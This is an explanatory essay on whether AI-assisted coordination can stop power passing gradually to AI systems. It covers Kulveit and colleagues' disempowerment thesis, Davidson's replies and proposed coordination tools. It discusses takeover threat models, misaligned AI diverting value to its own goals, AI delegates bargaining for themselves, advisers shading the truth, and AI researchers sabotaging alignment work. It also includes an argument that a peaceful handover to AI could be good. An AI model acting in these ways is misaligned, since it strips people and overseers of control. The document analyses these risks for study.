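# Whether AI-assisted human coordination can keep power from passing to AI systems

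## How competition could pass power to AI systems, and the reply that better coordination will stop it

Firms, governments and individuals already let AI systems make some decisions for them, such as which products to recommend or which shares to trade. They may hand over far more, including the most important ones. Some researchers expect competition to drive this even where most of the people involved would prefer that humans decide. Others reply that AI will also make it easier for people to reach agreements and keep them, so people could jointly refuse to hand over decisions even if anyone who refused alone would lose out to competitors.

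### Two firms and a faster decision-maker

Take two firms that sell the same thing to the same customers. Each must choose whether people stay in charge of its major decisions (what to invest in, whom to hire, which suppliers to use) or whether AI systems take them over. The AI systems are faster. In this example they also serve the owners' wider aims less well than the present managers do, and the owners know it. Suppose the results are worth the following points, with firm A's score first:

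| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A hands over | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps people in charge, A earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by handing control to AI, because the faster firm takes customers from the slower one. If B hands over control, A earns 0 by keeping people in charge and 1 by handing over too. A therefore earns one point more by handing over, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hand over and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by keeping people in charge. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call a choice that is better whatever the other player does a dominant strategy. The owners could study the table together, understand it fully, and still end up in the bottom right corner.

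This kind of outcome is a *coordination failure*, meaning that all parties like it less than another outcome they could have reached by acting together. The numbers are invented, and different ones could change the result. If the AI systems served both firms so well that a joint handover was worth 5 to each, both would still hand over, and neither would regret it. If a firm were sure to be fined more than one point for handing over, keeping people in charge would be its better choice whatever its rival did.

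*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) claims that in the race to develop AI, as in the table, advancing beats restraint whatever competitors choose, because a firm that falls behind may lose its market for good. Its example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, took on a "capped-profit" form in 2019 and became a public benefit corporation in 2025 to remove limits on fundraising. These changes show that OpenAI was under pressure, but the paper's claim also requires that restraint would have been the worse choice even if every rival had held back too, and one company's history cannot establish that.

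Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the decision to delegate to AI systems, as opposed to the decision to develop them, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than managers at investment, supply chains and the allocation of resources, so that a firm with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. Firms also have a financial reason to delegate. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for machines. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

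That last pressure affects when a handover becomes hard to undo. If a board lets an AI system choose suppliers but could take the job back next month, it has lost little control. Ten years later, the staff who knew the suppliers may have left without anyone training successors, and the firm may lose its customers if it delays by a month. In that case, the board still signs the decisions but can no longer refuse them. Here, a *transfer of power* means a change after which AI systems make consequential decisions that people can no longer reverse or refuse in practice.

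A *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. A company's owners, for example, are the principal of the manager they hire, or of an AI system that does the manager's job. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what its principal wants. Kulveit and colleagues also use the word for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies people's preferences. Some apparent disagreements come from this difference in usage, because every firm could own an AI system that obeys it perfectly while the economy as a whole satisfied people's preferences less and less.

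### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The two-firm game concerns a single market. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that similar pressures act on the economy, culture and the state together. Under their gradual disempowerment thesis, people could lose their influence over all three step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people even as well as they do. It is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on these institutions' dependence on human labour and thought, which nobody designed. They have never been able to run without either, so they have had to keep people alive, fairly capable and fairly willing.

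In the economy, people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. Payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI systems do the work, that money will no longer go mainly to workers, and what the economy produces will depend less on what most people want.

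States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. For a time, rivalry between states even helped the public, because rulers who wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, as a sign of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the people it still needs and give less attention to the rest. Even totalitarian states have so far needed human police and soldiers, who may refuse orders, and automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check.

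The argument about culture is evolutionary. Ideas and practices have needed people to carry them, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear too. AI systems that write, select and pass on cultural material would weaken this limit, and a thoroughly anti-human ideology could spread further than before.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread damage from one to the others as easily as they can contain it. A company that profits from replacing staff with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on swaying public opinion, obtain rules that favour further replacement, and profit again. Fixing a problem in one area can also create a problem in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. That makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on the continued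 goodwill of a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

This argument is conditional and rests mostly on historical analogy. The steady labour share shows how much the present economy relies on people, but we cannot infer from it how institutions would behave if they no longer needed people. No such society has existed, and even oil states, the nearest case, still employ human soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for measurements that nobody has yet, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

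They also ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "Not necessarily". One reason is the spillover just described: people who try to use the state to protect their economic position may find that economic power already influences the state. Another is that AI may make human coordination harder. A government that needs its citizens less could also gain unprecedented influence over what they believe and do, and could learn to predict unrest and shut it down before it built up any pressure. They say this "might" happen and don't estimate how large the effect would be.

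Countries deciding whether to restrict AI face the same problem as the firms in the two-firm game. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people influential, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that the success of these limits will depend on international coordination. But their proposed remedies include AI delegates (AI systems that negotiate or decide for a human principal), better forecasting, and tools for collective bargaining. They don't see AI only as an obstacle to agreement, so they disagree with the optimists less than it first appears.

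### The coordination argument

Tom Davidson, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, replied to the paper in 2025 in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that he labelled "very rough". He asked how the process would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories. They would presumably want truthful AI advisers and be able to get them, and those advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control. Davidson asked why they would not then make a deal, since few people would need to agree and they would probably face the same choice many times, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

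Davidson gives four reasons to think that coordination would not be too hard. Governments can regulate companies, so a government could impose the fine in the two-firm game. There are few big AI companies, and few states lead in AI. Truthful AI and "coordination tech" will help a lot if someone solves alignment. He adds elsewhere in the notes that a gradual process leaves time to watch and respond, and that powerful AI could help with the response.

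The *coordination argument* is the claim that AI will make human agreement easy enough to prevent the transfer of power. Only the last of Davidson's reasons depends on AI. The others concern the number of parties and who has authority over whom. How strong these reasons are depends on who has to agree. Only a handful of companies build the most capable systems, but any firm, ministry or household may decide to rely on one. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a long and sympathetic review of the paper, argues that if people cannot coordinate to pause AI development, they will find it much harder to coordinate on limiting its use, where everyone competes with everyone. A defender of Davidson can answer that governments routinely regulate large numbers of firms, and that a few developers could write limits into the systems they sell.

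The reply also depends on the AI systems being aligned. An AI adviser that shades the truth will not warn its principal in time, and an AI delegate with different goals from its principal will bargain for its own. Davidson accepts this, and says he is much more sympathetic to the thesis if alignment remains unsolved. Coordination also might not protect most people, since a bargain among a few dozen leaders could keep power in human hands while leaving most people with very little of it. Davidson regards that concentration of power as a serious risk in its own right. Critics have disputed several steps in his argument, including whether well-informed leaders could agree on how to split the gains from cooperating.

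What would the tools be? Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which the research organisation published in April 2026, describes the following *coordination tools*:

- Fast facilitation: an AI mediator interviews the members of a group in private and redrafts proposals until it finds one with broad backing.
- Automated negotiation: AI delegates look for a deal on their principals' behalf, with a neutral AI system between them.
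- Cheap arbitration: an AI adjudicator hears disputes about an agreement and settles them quickly.
- Background networking: AI systems find people who would gain from dealing with each other and introduce them.
- Structured transparency: citizens examine in detail what their institutions do, without exposing sensitive information.
- Confidential monitoring and verification: a trusted AI system inspects secret records and tells the other side only whether a party has kept the deal.
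- "Charter tech": AI systems help people foresee how a proposed rule or institution will affect their ability to coordinate later.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns that competition may encourage societies to hand functions over to AI systems in ways that erode human control. It also describes a possible remedy that would arrive at the same time. Two AI delegates could tell each other their principals' secrets, work out an agreement, and then forget everything except its terms, which human envoys cannot do.

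Most of these tools are still proposals. Forethought writes that the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation "isn't possible today", and that nobody yet knows how to make a delegate serve its principal's deeper interests over short-term gratification. It thinks some of these tools may be nearly necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI, because developers will probably race if they can't coordinate. But the tools would also help price-fixers, criminal gangs and coup plotters, and AI companies could use them to collude against everyone else.

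*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a subtler hazard, in which a well-coordinated group loses control because it invited AI to help it decide what to aim for. AI systems for business strategy typically pursue what is easy to measure over a short period, such as revenue, costs or market share. A company that takes its goals from such a system may gradually drop the values it never managed to quantify. This can happen without any competitor, so a treaty between rivals would not prevent it.

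### Five questions

The coordination argument depends on the answers to several questions, which are best taken in order because a "no" to any of the first four seriously weakens the argument, whatever the later answers are.

1. Is the transfer of power a coordination failure? If the owners in the two-firm game would hand over even without a rival, or would be glad afterwards that both had done so, a missing agreement is not what went wrong.
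2. Can people agree? The game has two identical players and one obvious bargain. Real parties want different things, and may not know what they want.
3. Can they check? A firm could promise to keep people in charge and then have its managers sign whatever the AI system drafts. From outside the two may look the same.
4. Can they bind themselves? Each firm still gains a point by breaking the deal, so a promise needs something behind it, and whatever enforces the promise holds power of its own.
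5. Do AI systems gain more from the same tools than people do? Here the argument needs the answer to be no. If AI systems find partners, strike deals and police them better than people can, cheaper coordination could speed up the transfer it was meant to stop.

In the comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author wrote that the empirical crux is whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Several small states in an arms race, for example, might each have an AI diplomat far more capable than any human one. The diplomats might end the race. They might also compete to be the first to commit to positions they could not retreat from, or the states with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that it would eventually disempower them. The co-author claimed that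 even fully aligned AI representatives would not necessarily solve such problems in people's favour, but was not certain.

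## Which transfers of power better coordination could prevent

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks much depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is easy, people may be fine, but if it is hard, they may lose power even though they see it happening. If coordination took no effort, it would prevent the transfers of power that everyone in a position to cause them would rather avoid, but not those that somebody in that position wants.

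Coordination tools may help prevent a transfer of power to AI systems if every party that matters would sign an agreement against it, supposing the agreement took no effort to reach and were certain to hold. A party matters here if it could carry out the transfer whatever the others had agreed, or if its doing so would force the others to follow. If all such parties would sign, the obstacle is reaching, checking and enforcing the agreement. If one would refuse, something other than poor coordination drives the transfer.

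The owners in the two-firm game pass, because an agreement gives them 3 points each and competition gives them 1. If a joint handover were instead worth 4 points to firm A, which has good AI, and half a point to firm B, which doesn't, A would prefer the handover and refuse to sign. But B would gain 2.5 points from an agreement and A would lose only 1, so B could give A 2 points to sign, and both would end up ahead. If B had nothing that A wanted, the handover would go through. If the two firms' managers also lost 10 points between them, their loss would be bigger than anything the owners have at stake, but it wouldn't change the outcome, because the owners can act without the managers and the managers have nothing to offer. A party's preferences affect the outcome only if the others need its consent or want something it has.

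### Firms that replace their managers

Owners and boards decide whether to replace a firm's managers with AI. The managers and many workers would sign an agreement against it, but their threat to quit loses its force once AI can do their jobs, so the outcome depends on the owners.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that capital owners have little to fear, because if wages disappear, income will flow to them, and they are people. An owner could tell AI systems to make as much money as possible, never check on them, and compete perfectly well without the systems needing to own anything. She would give up the decisions but keep the money. She may think this a good bargain, in which case she has no reason to sign an agreement against handing over decisions, whether or not she has a rival.

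She may be wrong about keeping the money. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people who own a highly productive AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held almost all the capital and controlled politics but lost its dominance within one or two centuries. The longest reply to Davidson, apparently by Jan Kulveit, argues that it is hard to own a slice of the whole economy while technology is turning it into a different one. Another commenter in the thread noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A good reply was that such rules would shut out AI systems at least as firmly as people, so they would shift wealth towards the people with access without giving AI systems a special advantage.

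A landed aristocrat in 1780 might gladly have signed a pact against factories, but the pact also needed the people building the factories, who would have refused. Firms today could divide in the same way, between owners who expect to lose and owners who expect to win. The two-firm game passes the test easily because it has no owners who expect to win.

AI systems might also become competitors themselves. Davidson expects competition to push any wages they earn down towards the price of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. A commenter replied that by this reasoning no company could grow, yet some companies earn more than they spend and build lasting advantages. Davidson accepted that wages would not fall exactly to that price, but he thought they would come close. If AI systems did accumulate property, an agreement among human owners would not cover all the competitors.

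### States that automate their armed forces

Suppose two equally strong rival states would each rather keep officers in charge of their weapons, but each automates for fear that the other will. They remain evenly matched, but now neither can slow its forces to human speed without risking defeat. Both governments would sign a free and reliable agreement to avoid this. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the two-firm game and is where coordination tools could help most.

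The result changes when the states differ. A country with few young people and plenty of advanced chips may want automated forces even if its rival has none, because they make up for the soldiers it lacks. It would agree to forgo them only in return for something, such as a guarantee of its borders. A ruler who fears his own army has a reason to automate that no treaty with a foreign rival can remove, because automated forces would obey an order to fire on a crowd. The soldiers and the crowd would strongly favor an agreement, but they have no part in the negotiations between governments, and automation takes away their bargaining power, which is the soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

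A government may also be too divided to enter an agreement as a single party. Duvenaud imagines a state that uses a slightly superhuman AI system internally. Some officials want its written principles to favour world peace and others want domestic interests to come first, so the system ends up with a muddle of both. Factions keep competing to edit the principles. The state never works out how to cooperate with other countries, and the system drifts towards expanding one power structure while everyone else permanently loses influence. In this scenario, cooperation abroad fails because the state's own factions disagree, so a tool that serves "the government" has to serve one faction or reconcile them.

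### A state that lives on AI revenue

If a government drew nearly all its income from taxes on AI companies and no longer needed its citizens to work, pay taxes or fight, power would rest with the officials who control the state and the people who own the companies. Citizens would sign an agreement that let them keep a share of power, but the officials and owners could refuse and lose little.

The citizens have lost the leverage they had while the state relied on them. A commenter under Davidson's notes thought that even terrible governments have mostly avoided starving or killing a large fraction of their citizens because they needed them. There are dreadful exceptions, such as Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, so being needed has never fully protected people, but it has made mistreating them more damaging to governments. If nobody needs people's work, a general strike puts no pressure on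 the government, however well an AI system has organised it.

Citizens would still have votes. One sceptic, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, fairly asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods, though the sceptic admitted that this position was far from airtight. People don't need a job to vote, but their vote depends on those who command the police and army accepting the result. So far, those commanders have had to consider whether their own forces, and the workers who supply them, would put up with a stolen election, and automation removes much of that worry.

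Giving every citizen a loyal AI delegate would not restore what they had lost. Duvenaud compares the citizens to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans sincerely represent the monkeys and see what is happening, but they can't always take part in creating wealth as freely as humans who work only for themselves, and over time they become a small, weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then rent ruins them. Duvenaud concedes that the scenario is complicated. In response to a different comparison with monkeys, Davidson pointed out that much of an AI economy would exist to supply people, whereas no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys.

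Citizens have leverage now and could use it before they lose it. Davidson sketches an arrangement in which the state taxes AI, gives everyone some of the money, and legally requires them to invest it and live only on the returns. Each person would then have an income that does not depend on the state choosing to be generous again every year. Kulveit reportedly replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why this would be a bigger problem than it is today, when property already depends entirely on the state. Another commenter answered that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If citizens and the state struck a bargain today, both would have bargaining power, but the state would later have every reason to break the agreement. The test excludes this problem by stipulating that the agreement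 is certain to hold.

### Audiences that choose AI-made culture

Listeners can come to prefer songs written by AI systems without being forced to. A listener who chooses what she enjoys most, and is happy for others to do the same, gains nothing from an agreement to stop choosing those songs. Human musicians would sign it, but their music is all they can offer audiences, so they have little to bargain with once audiences prefer something else. Most companies that sell AI-made culture would refuse.

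Part of the case is still a coordination failure. A teenager may use an app that she wishes nobody in her class used, because if only she quit, she would miss everything her friends do there. She would sign an agreement to quit if they did. Competition between companies can have a similar effect. Davidson said that people would control the AI systems that produce culture because they would own them. A commenter replied that people would own shares in companies competing to produce the most clickable material.

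A harder problem is that the test takes people's wants as given, although culture changes them. Davidson expects audiences to protect themselves, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose well will flourish and be copied. According to the reply attributed to Kulveit, this is too much an economist's view, because culture is partly what consumers "are made of", so whoever produces most of it can shape what audiences demand. As an example, the reply claims that people in India and Pakistan with very little money influence right-wing American discourse through anonymous social media accounts, and even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. This is an anecdote with no measurement behind it, but it illustrates the difference between having money and deciding what people with money believe.

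The result of the test can therefore depend on when it is applied. A population might agree this year to keep human culture dominant but refuse in twenty years, after growing fond of the alternative.

One commenter was more hopeful. The commenter argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because no flatterer was as witty, whereas AI could make witty content easy to produce. Even if groups that favour people funded 1 per cent of all content and groups that favour AI funded the rest, the commenter thought the two kinds might be about equally engaging, and audiences could then choose the message they preferred. If so, a fairly small organised effort would be enough, without an agreement among billions of people.

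Some people would refuse on principle to join an agreement to keep power from AI systems. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical standpoint. He noted that the aristocracy also lost influence and that few people now regret it. A similar proposal is that people might come to count AI systems as people and so mind less about sharing control with them. Duvenaud replied that anyone who learns to value whoever ends up in charge will, by definition, approve of any takeover. He would rather ask whether the new rulers will value us. Other people reject collective control as such, and *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* points out that the problem is especially hard for them.

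### Why leaders with good advice might still let it happen

Davidson asked why a handful of leaders with truthful advisers would fail to keep their power. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied under his notes that some leaders would give it up knowingly. A leader might accept a deal that gives her a hundred years of wealth and power, after which her AI takes full control of her domain. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, because even those who care about the distant future have to survive the near term. The co-author thinks the race to develop AI already works this way.

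The free-agreement test gives different results for the two leaders. The leader who likes the trade would refuse the agreement. The leader who copies her out of fear would sign it, but that would achieve little unless she signed too. If she is strong enough, her preference for the present determines what everyone else has to do.

Davidson had himself considered a smaller trade, in which each group might accept a 1 per cent higher chance of catastrophe after twenty years in return for 5 per cent more relative status until then. If twenty groups of equal standing do this and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20). The gains in status cancel out, because the groups can't all rise relative to one another. All twenty would be better off agreeing not to make the trade, provided they care at all about what happens after the twenty years. So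 a trade for relative standing can be a coordination failure even though each group makes it willingly. A trade for a century of personal luxury is different, because one leader's enjoyment doesn't cancel another's. Davidson doubts that many people would accept such trades, because he expects them to have very long lives ahead and to become more cautious once a comfortable life is guaranteed.

Another commenter agreed that truthful and aligned AI advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but objected that political leaders today regularly appoint bad advisers or listen to them. *Advice and Competence* (2025) gives this objection some theoretical support. It models a government leader who relies on officials for expertise, and finds that she prefers advisers of limited competence under several assumptions about who knows what. The model concerns human officials, and its result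 may not carry over to AI advisers. But it does show that a leader can have a strategic reason to turn down the best advice available, so offering her better advice does not ensure that she will take it.

Davidson responded by narrowing his claim. He thinks advisers are more likely to give enough warning of a future in which everybody dies or loses all power than of one that is just much worse than it could have been. The distinction matters for coordination because a leader has more reason to call her rivals if she hears that she will die than if she hears that her grandchildren will have less say than they might have had.

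### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson argued that leaders could coordinate, then tried to describe a world in which they don't. It has about twenty leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs with their own AI, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt and sell the systems. The AI systems are misaligned but do not seek power, and people still benefit from using them. In the extreme version, a person who wants to compete must use systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they produce to their own goals and return the rest to her.

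People adopt beliefs that excuse letting power pass to AI systems. Some decide that AI systems deserve to inherit the world, and others stop caring about anything more than twenty years away. Few want an AI that tells them they are wasting humanity's future, so companies stop selling AI that is honest about certain topics. The minority who still want the truth may hold less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and most people take their warnings as insults.

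Davidson gives several reasons why the elites in this world don't stop it, all of which would hold even if agreements took no effort to make, verify or enforce. Hundreds of senior laboratory staff, officials and owners would have to act together, and in democracies the checks and balances make this harder. The decision-makers don't expect to die, so they have little selfish reason to act. Their ideologies lead them to believe that nothing is being lost, or that nobody can do anything about it. And some parties hate each other too much to accept a deal that would help both, for which he cites Israel and Palestine, and Russia and Ukraine. Elsewhere he adds stubbornness and pride, which he doesn't expect AI to remove. He also lists the difficulty of verifying another country's AI and the need to hand over military power to make promises binding, but neither would be an obstacle if agreements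 were that easy.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. He expects power to be concentrated in fewer hands than the story assumes, which would make agreement easier. He also thinks radical cultural change usually happens as older generations die, and he expects people to stop dying of old age. A commenter replied that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and spend less time where culture and decisions are made, and that the same could happen to nearly everyone.

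### Misaligned AI, or power in a few hands

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI researchers, thinking over a hundred times faster than people, would work on the problem for years. They would probably solve it if they were fairly well aligned. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that slight misalignment could persist if it is very hard to work out what people would want on reflection.

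According to the reply attributed to Kulveit, whether the thesis requires misalignment depends on the definition of alignment. It doesn't if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad, but it does if an aligned system must carry out what humanity as a whole would want after thinking it through. Another question in the reply was whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state in general, officials may end up approving its decisions without any real say in them. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship. Davidson called the clarification useful but disagreed with the conclusion. He asked why the officials would not see their loss of power coming and change the system's goals.

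The co-author makes another argument that matters more for coordination. Even if researchers learn to build aligned AI, it may be much slower or more expensive than misaligned AI, a penalty known in AI safety as the *alignment tax*. Competitors who accept this penalty lose to those who don't, so misaligned systems spread even though everyone knows how to build aligned ones. This case easily passes the free-agreement test, because all the competitors would rather everyone accepted the penalty than no one did. Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand decisions to misaligned AI. He and the co-author largely agree about the mechanism, but differ about how large the tax will be and how hard it will be to get competitors to agree to accept it.

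However, leaders can concentrate power by coordinating well. Better bargaining tools could help a few dozen of them settle their disputes, keep control of AI systems and shut everyone else out.

Davidson also doesn't think that every transfer should fail. He says that when well-aligned AI could make major decisions better than people, leaving those decisions to people is like letting a ten-year-old make them. Someone who holds that view and has strong evidence that the AI is aligned would have a respectable reason to refuse the agreement.

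### Which causes the tools can reach

The causes sort as follows, assuming that the tools work as their designers hope:

| Cause of the transfer | Would the parties who matter sign? | What coordination tools could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that a rival will hand over first | Yes | Address it |
| An alignment tax that rivals refuse to pay | Yes, if all of them would pay it together | Address it |
| Trades of later risk for relative standing | Yes, if they care about the later period | Address it |
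| Hatred or pride between parties who would both gain | Often not, despite the gain | Help in part, through mediation |
| Leaders who lack good advice or avoid it | Perhaps, if they understood the danger | Help in part, by supplying advice |
| Tastes and beliefs that change along the way | It depends when someone asks them | Help in part, before the change |
| Citizens' loss of leverage | Citizens yes, rulers no | Little, unless citizens act early |
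| Owners or rulers who gain from the transfer | No, unless the losers can pay them | Little |
| A considered preference for rule by AI | No | Nothing |

Nobody knows how much of the danger belongs in each row, and the same event can belong in several. A government may automate its army because it fears both a neighbour and its own people, and a treaty with the neighbour would remove only the first fear. The rows where tools help in part are the hardest to judge, because the parties are unsure what they want, change their minds or are partly mistaken. A tool would have to help them work out what they want before it could help them get it.

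## Whether AI helps people agree on what they want

A union or town that wants to keep AI systems from making some decisions has to say which ones, and its members will start with different answers. AI mediators have helped small groups of strangers agree on short statements about public policy, and governments have used related tools to consult thousands of residents. But the same kind of AI is very good at changing people's minds. A group that agrees on a statement may also still have no influence over what happens.

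### How an AI mediator works

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that Google DeepMind built and tested on several thousand people. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", which meets each person privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. It works as follows:

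1. Each member of a group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32, which combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts. The members then rank these themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
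5. Each member privately criticises the statement.
6. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, holds another simulated election, and the members vote again.

The voting rule does a lot of the work. One suitable rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. (If no draft does, the rule compares chains of pairwise wins.) Suppose five people discuss the voting age and the second model predicts these rankings:

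| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it to 16 | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
| One | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it to 16 |

The local-elections draft wins because it beats each of the others three votes to two, even though only one person likes it best. If the system had counted only first choices, this draft would have come last. Adding a second draft with almost the same wording wouldn't split its support. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

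### What happened when groups used it

The 2024 study involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of whom the researchers recruited through an online crowdsourcing platform. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time.

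That is a modest win over amateurs, who also had no round of criticism to learn from, so we can't conclude that the machine would beat a professional. Its statements were longer (about 126 words against 105), but members agreed with them more even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's practical advantage is that it needs seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

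Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people's own views had moved. They scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 and a group that splits three to two scores 20. After deliberation, the score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

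When another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not rise, so seeing other views was not enough. Groups did seem to converge in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This suggests that the benefit may come from good private mediation, whether a person or a machine provides it.

Minority opinions ended up with more than their share of the wording, but slightly fewer people held them. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view. By the study's measure of the text, minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in those written after criticism. The majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in only 20 to 26 per cent.

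The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions in 2023, support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a mistake shared by everyone in a group will probably appear in the group's statement. The participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing. A group deciding which of its members' jobs to protect from automation would find it harder to agree.

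### What later work changed

The Habermas Machine has only mediated groups of up to five. Tessler and colleagues expected the method to extend to hundreds of people, because newer models can read a thousand opinions at once. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that when language models summarised 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and on how AI changes life, every model represented people less well if they considered their own opinion a minority one. These were ordinary summaries with no simulated election, so the Habermas Machine might do better. Large consultations, however, have relied on ordinary summaries. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports their use but notes that the result can also depend on the order in which the model receives the contributions.

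Other critics question what the machine is designed to achieve. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that participants ranked statements but never deliberated with one another. A high ranking shows that people found a statement acceptable, but they might have done so without understanding anyone else's reasons. I think this is a fair criticism of the comparison with human mediators, but it doesn't explain why views converged with a mediator and not without one.

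It leaves open whether the participants ended up with better reasons for their views or just more similar ones.

Philosophers have also asked whether agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may work against the free discussion that Habermas himself valued. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this, saying that a group statement can set out a disagreement and that people may endorse it because it describes everyone's position fairly. Such a statement would be more useful to a negotiator, who needs to know where the members differ, than a vague one that everyone likes. "AI should serve people", for example, doesn't tell her which decisions to refuse to hand over.

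*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey didn't show respondents what an AI mediator produces, so they might change their minds after trying one. If they don't, an AI-facilitated consultation about AI could lose the people who most want to limit the technology.

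Those who do join have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator speeds up the mediator's work, but people must still read, write and come back. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. But according to *The Deliberative Deficit*, the opinions that language models express in a simulated deliberation tend to drift towards the models' baseline views. This would be a serious fault in a tool for keeping decisions with people, because citizens would have handed over the step in which they work out what they want.

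### Two public consultations

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. According to the county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), nearly 8,000 residents spent a month discussing the future on Polis, an online platform where people submit short ideas and vote on one another's. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Participants made up only about 5 per cent of the population, but they cast at least 125 votes each on average.

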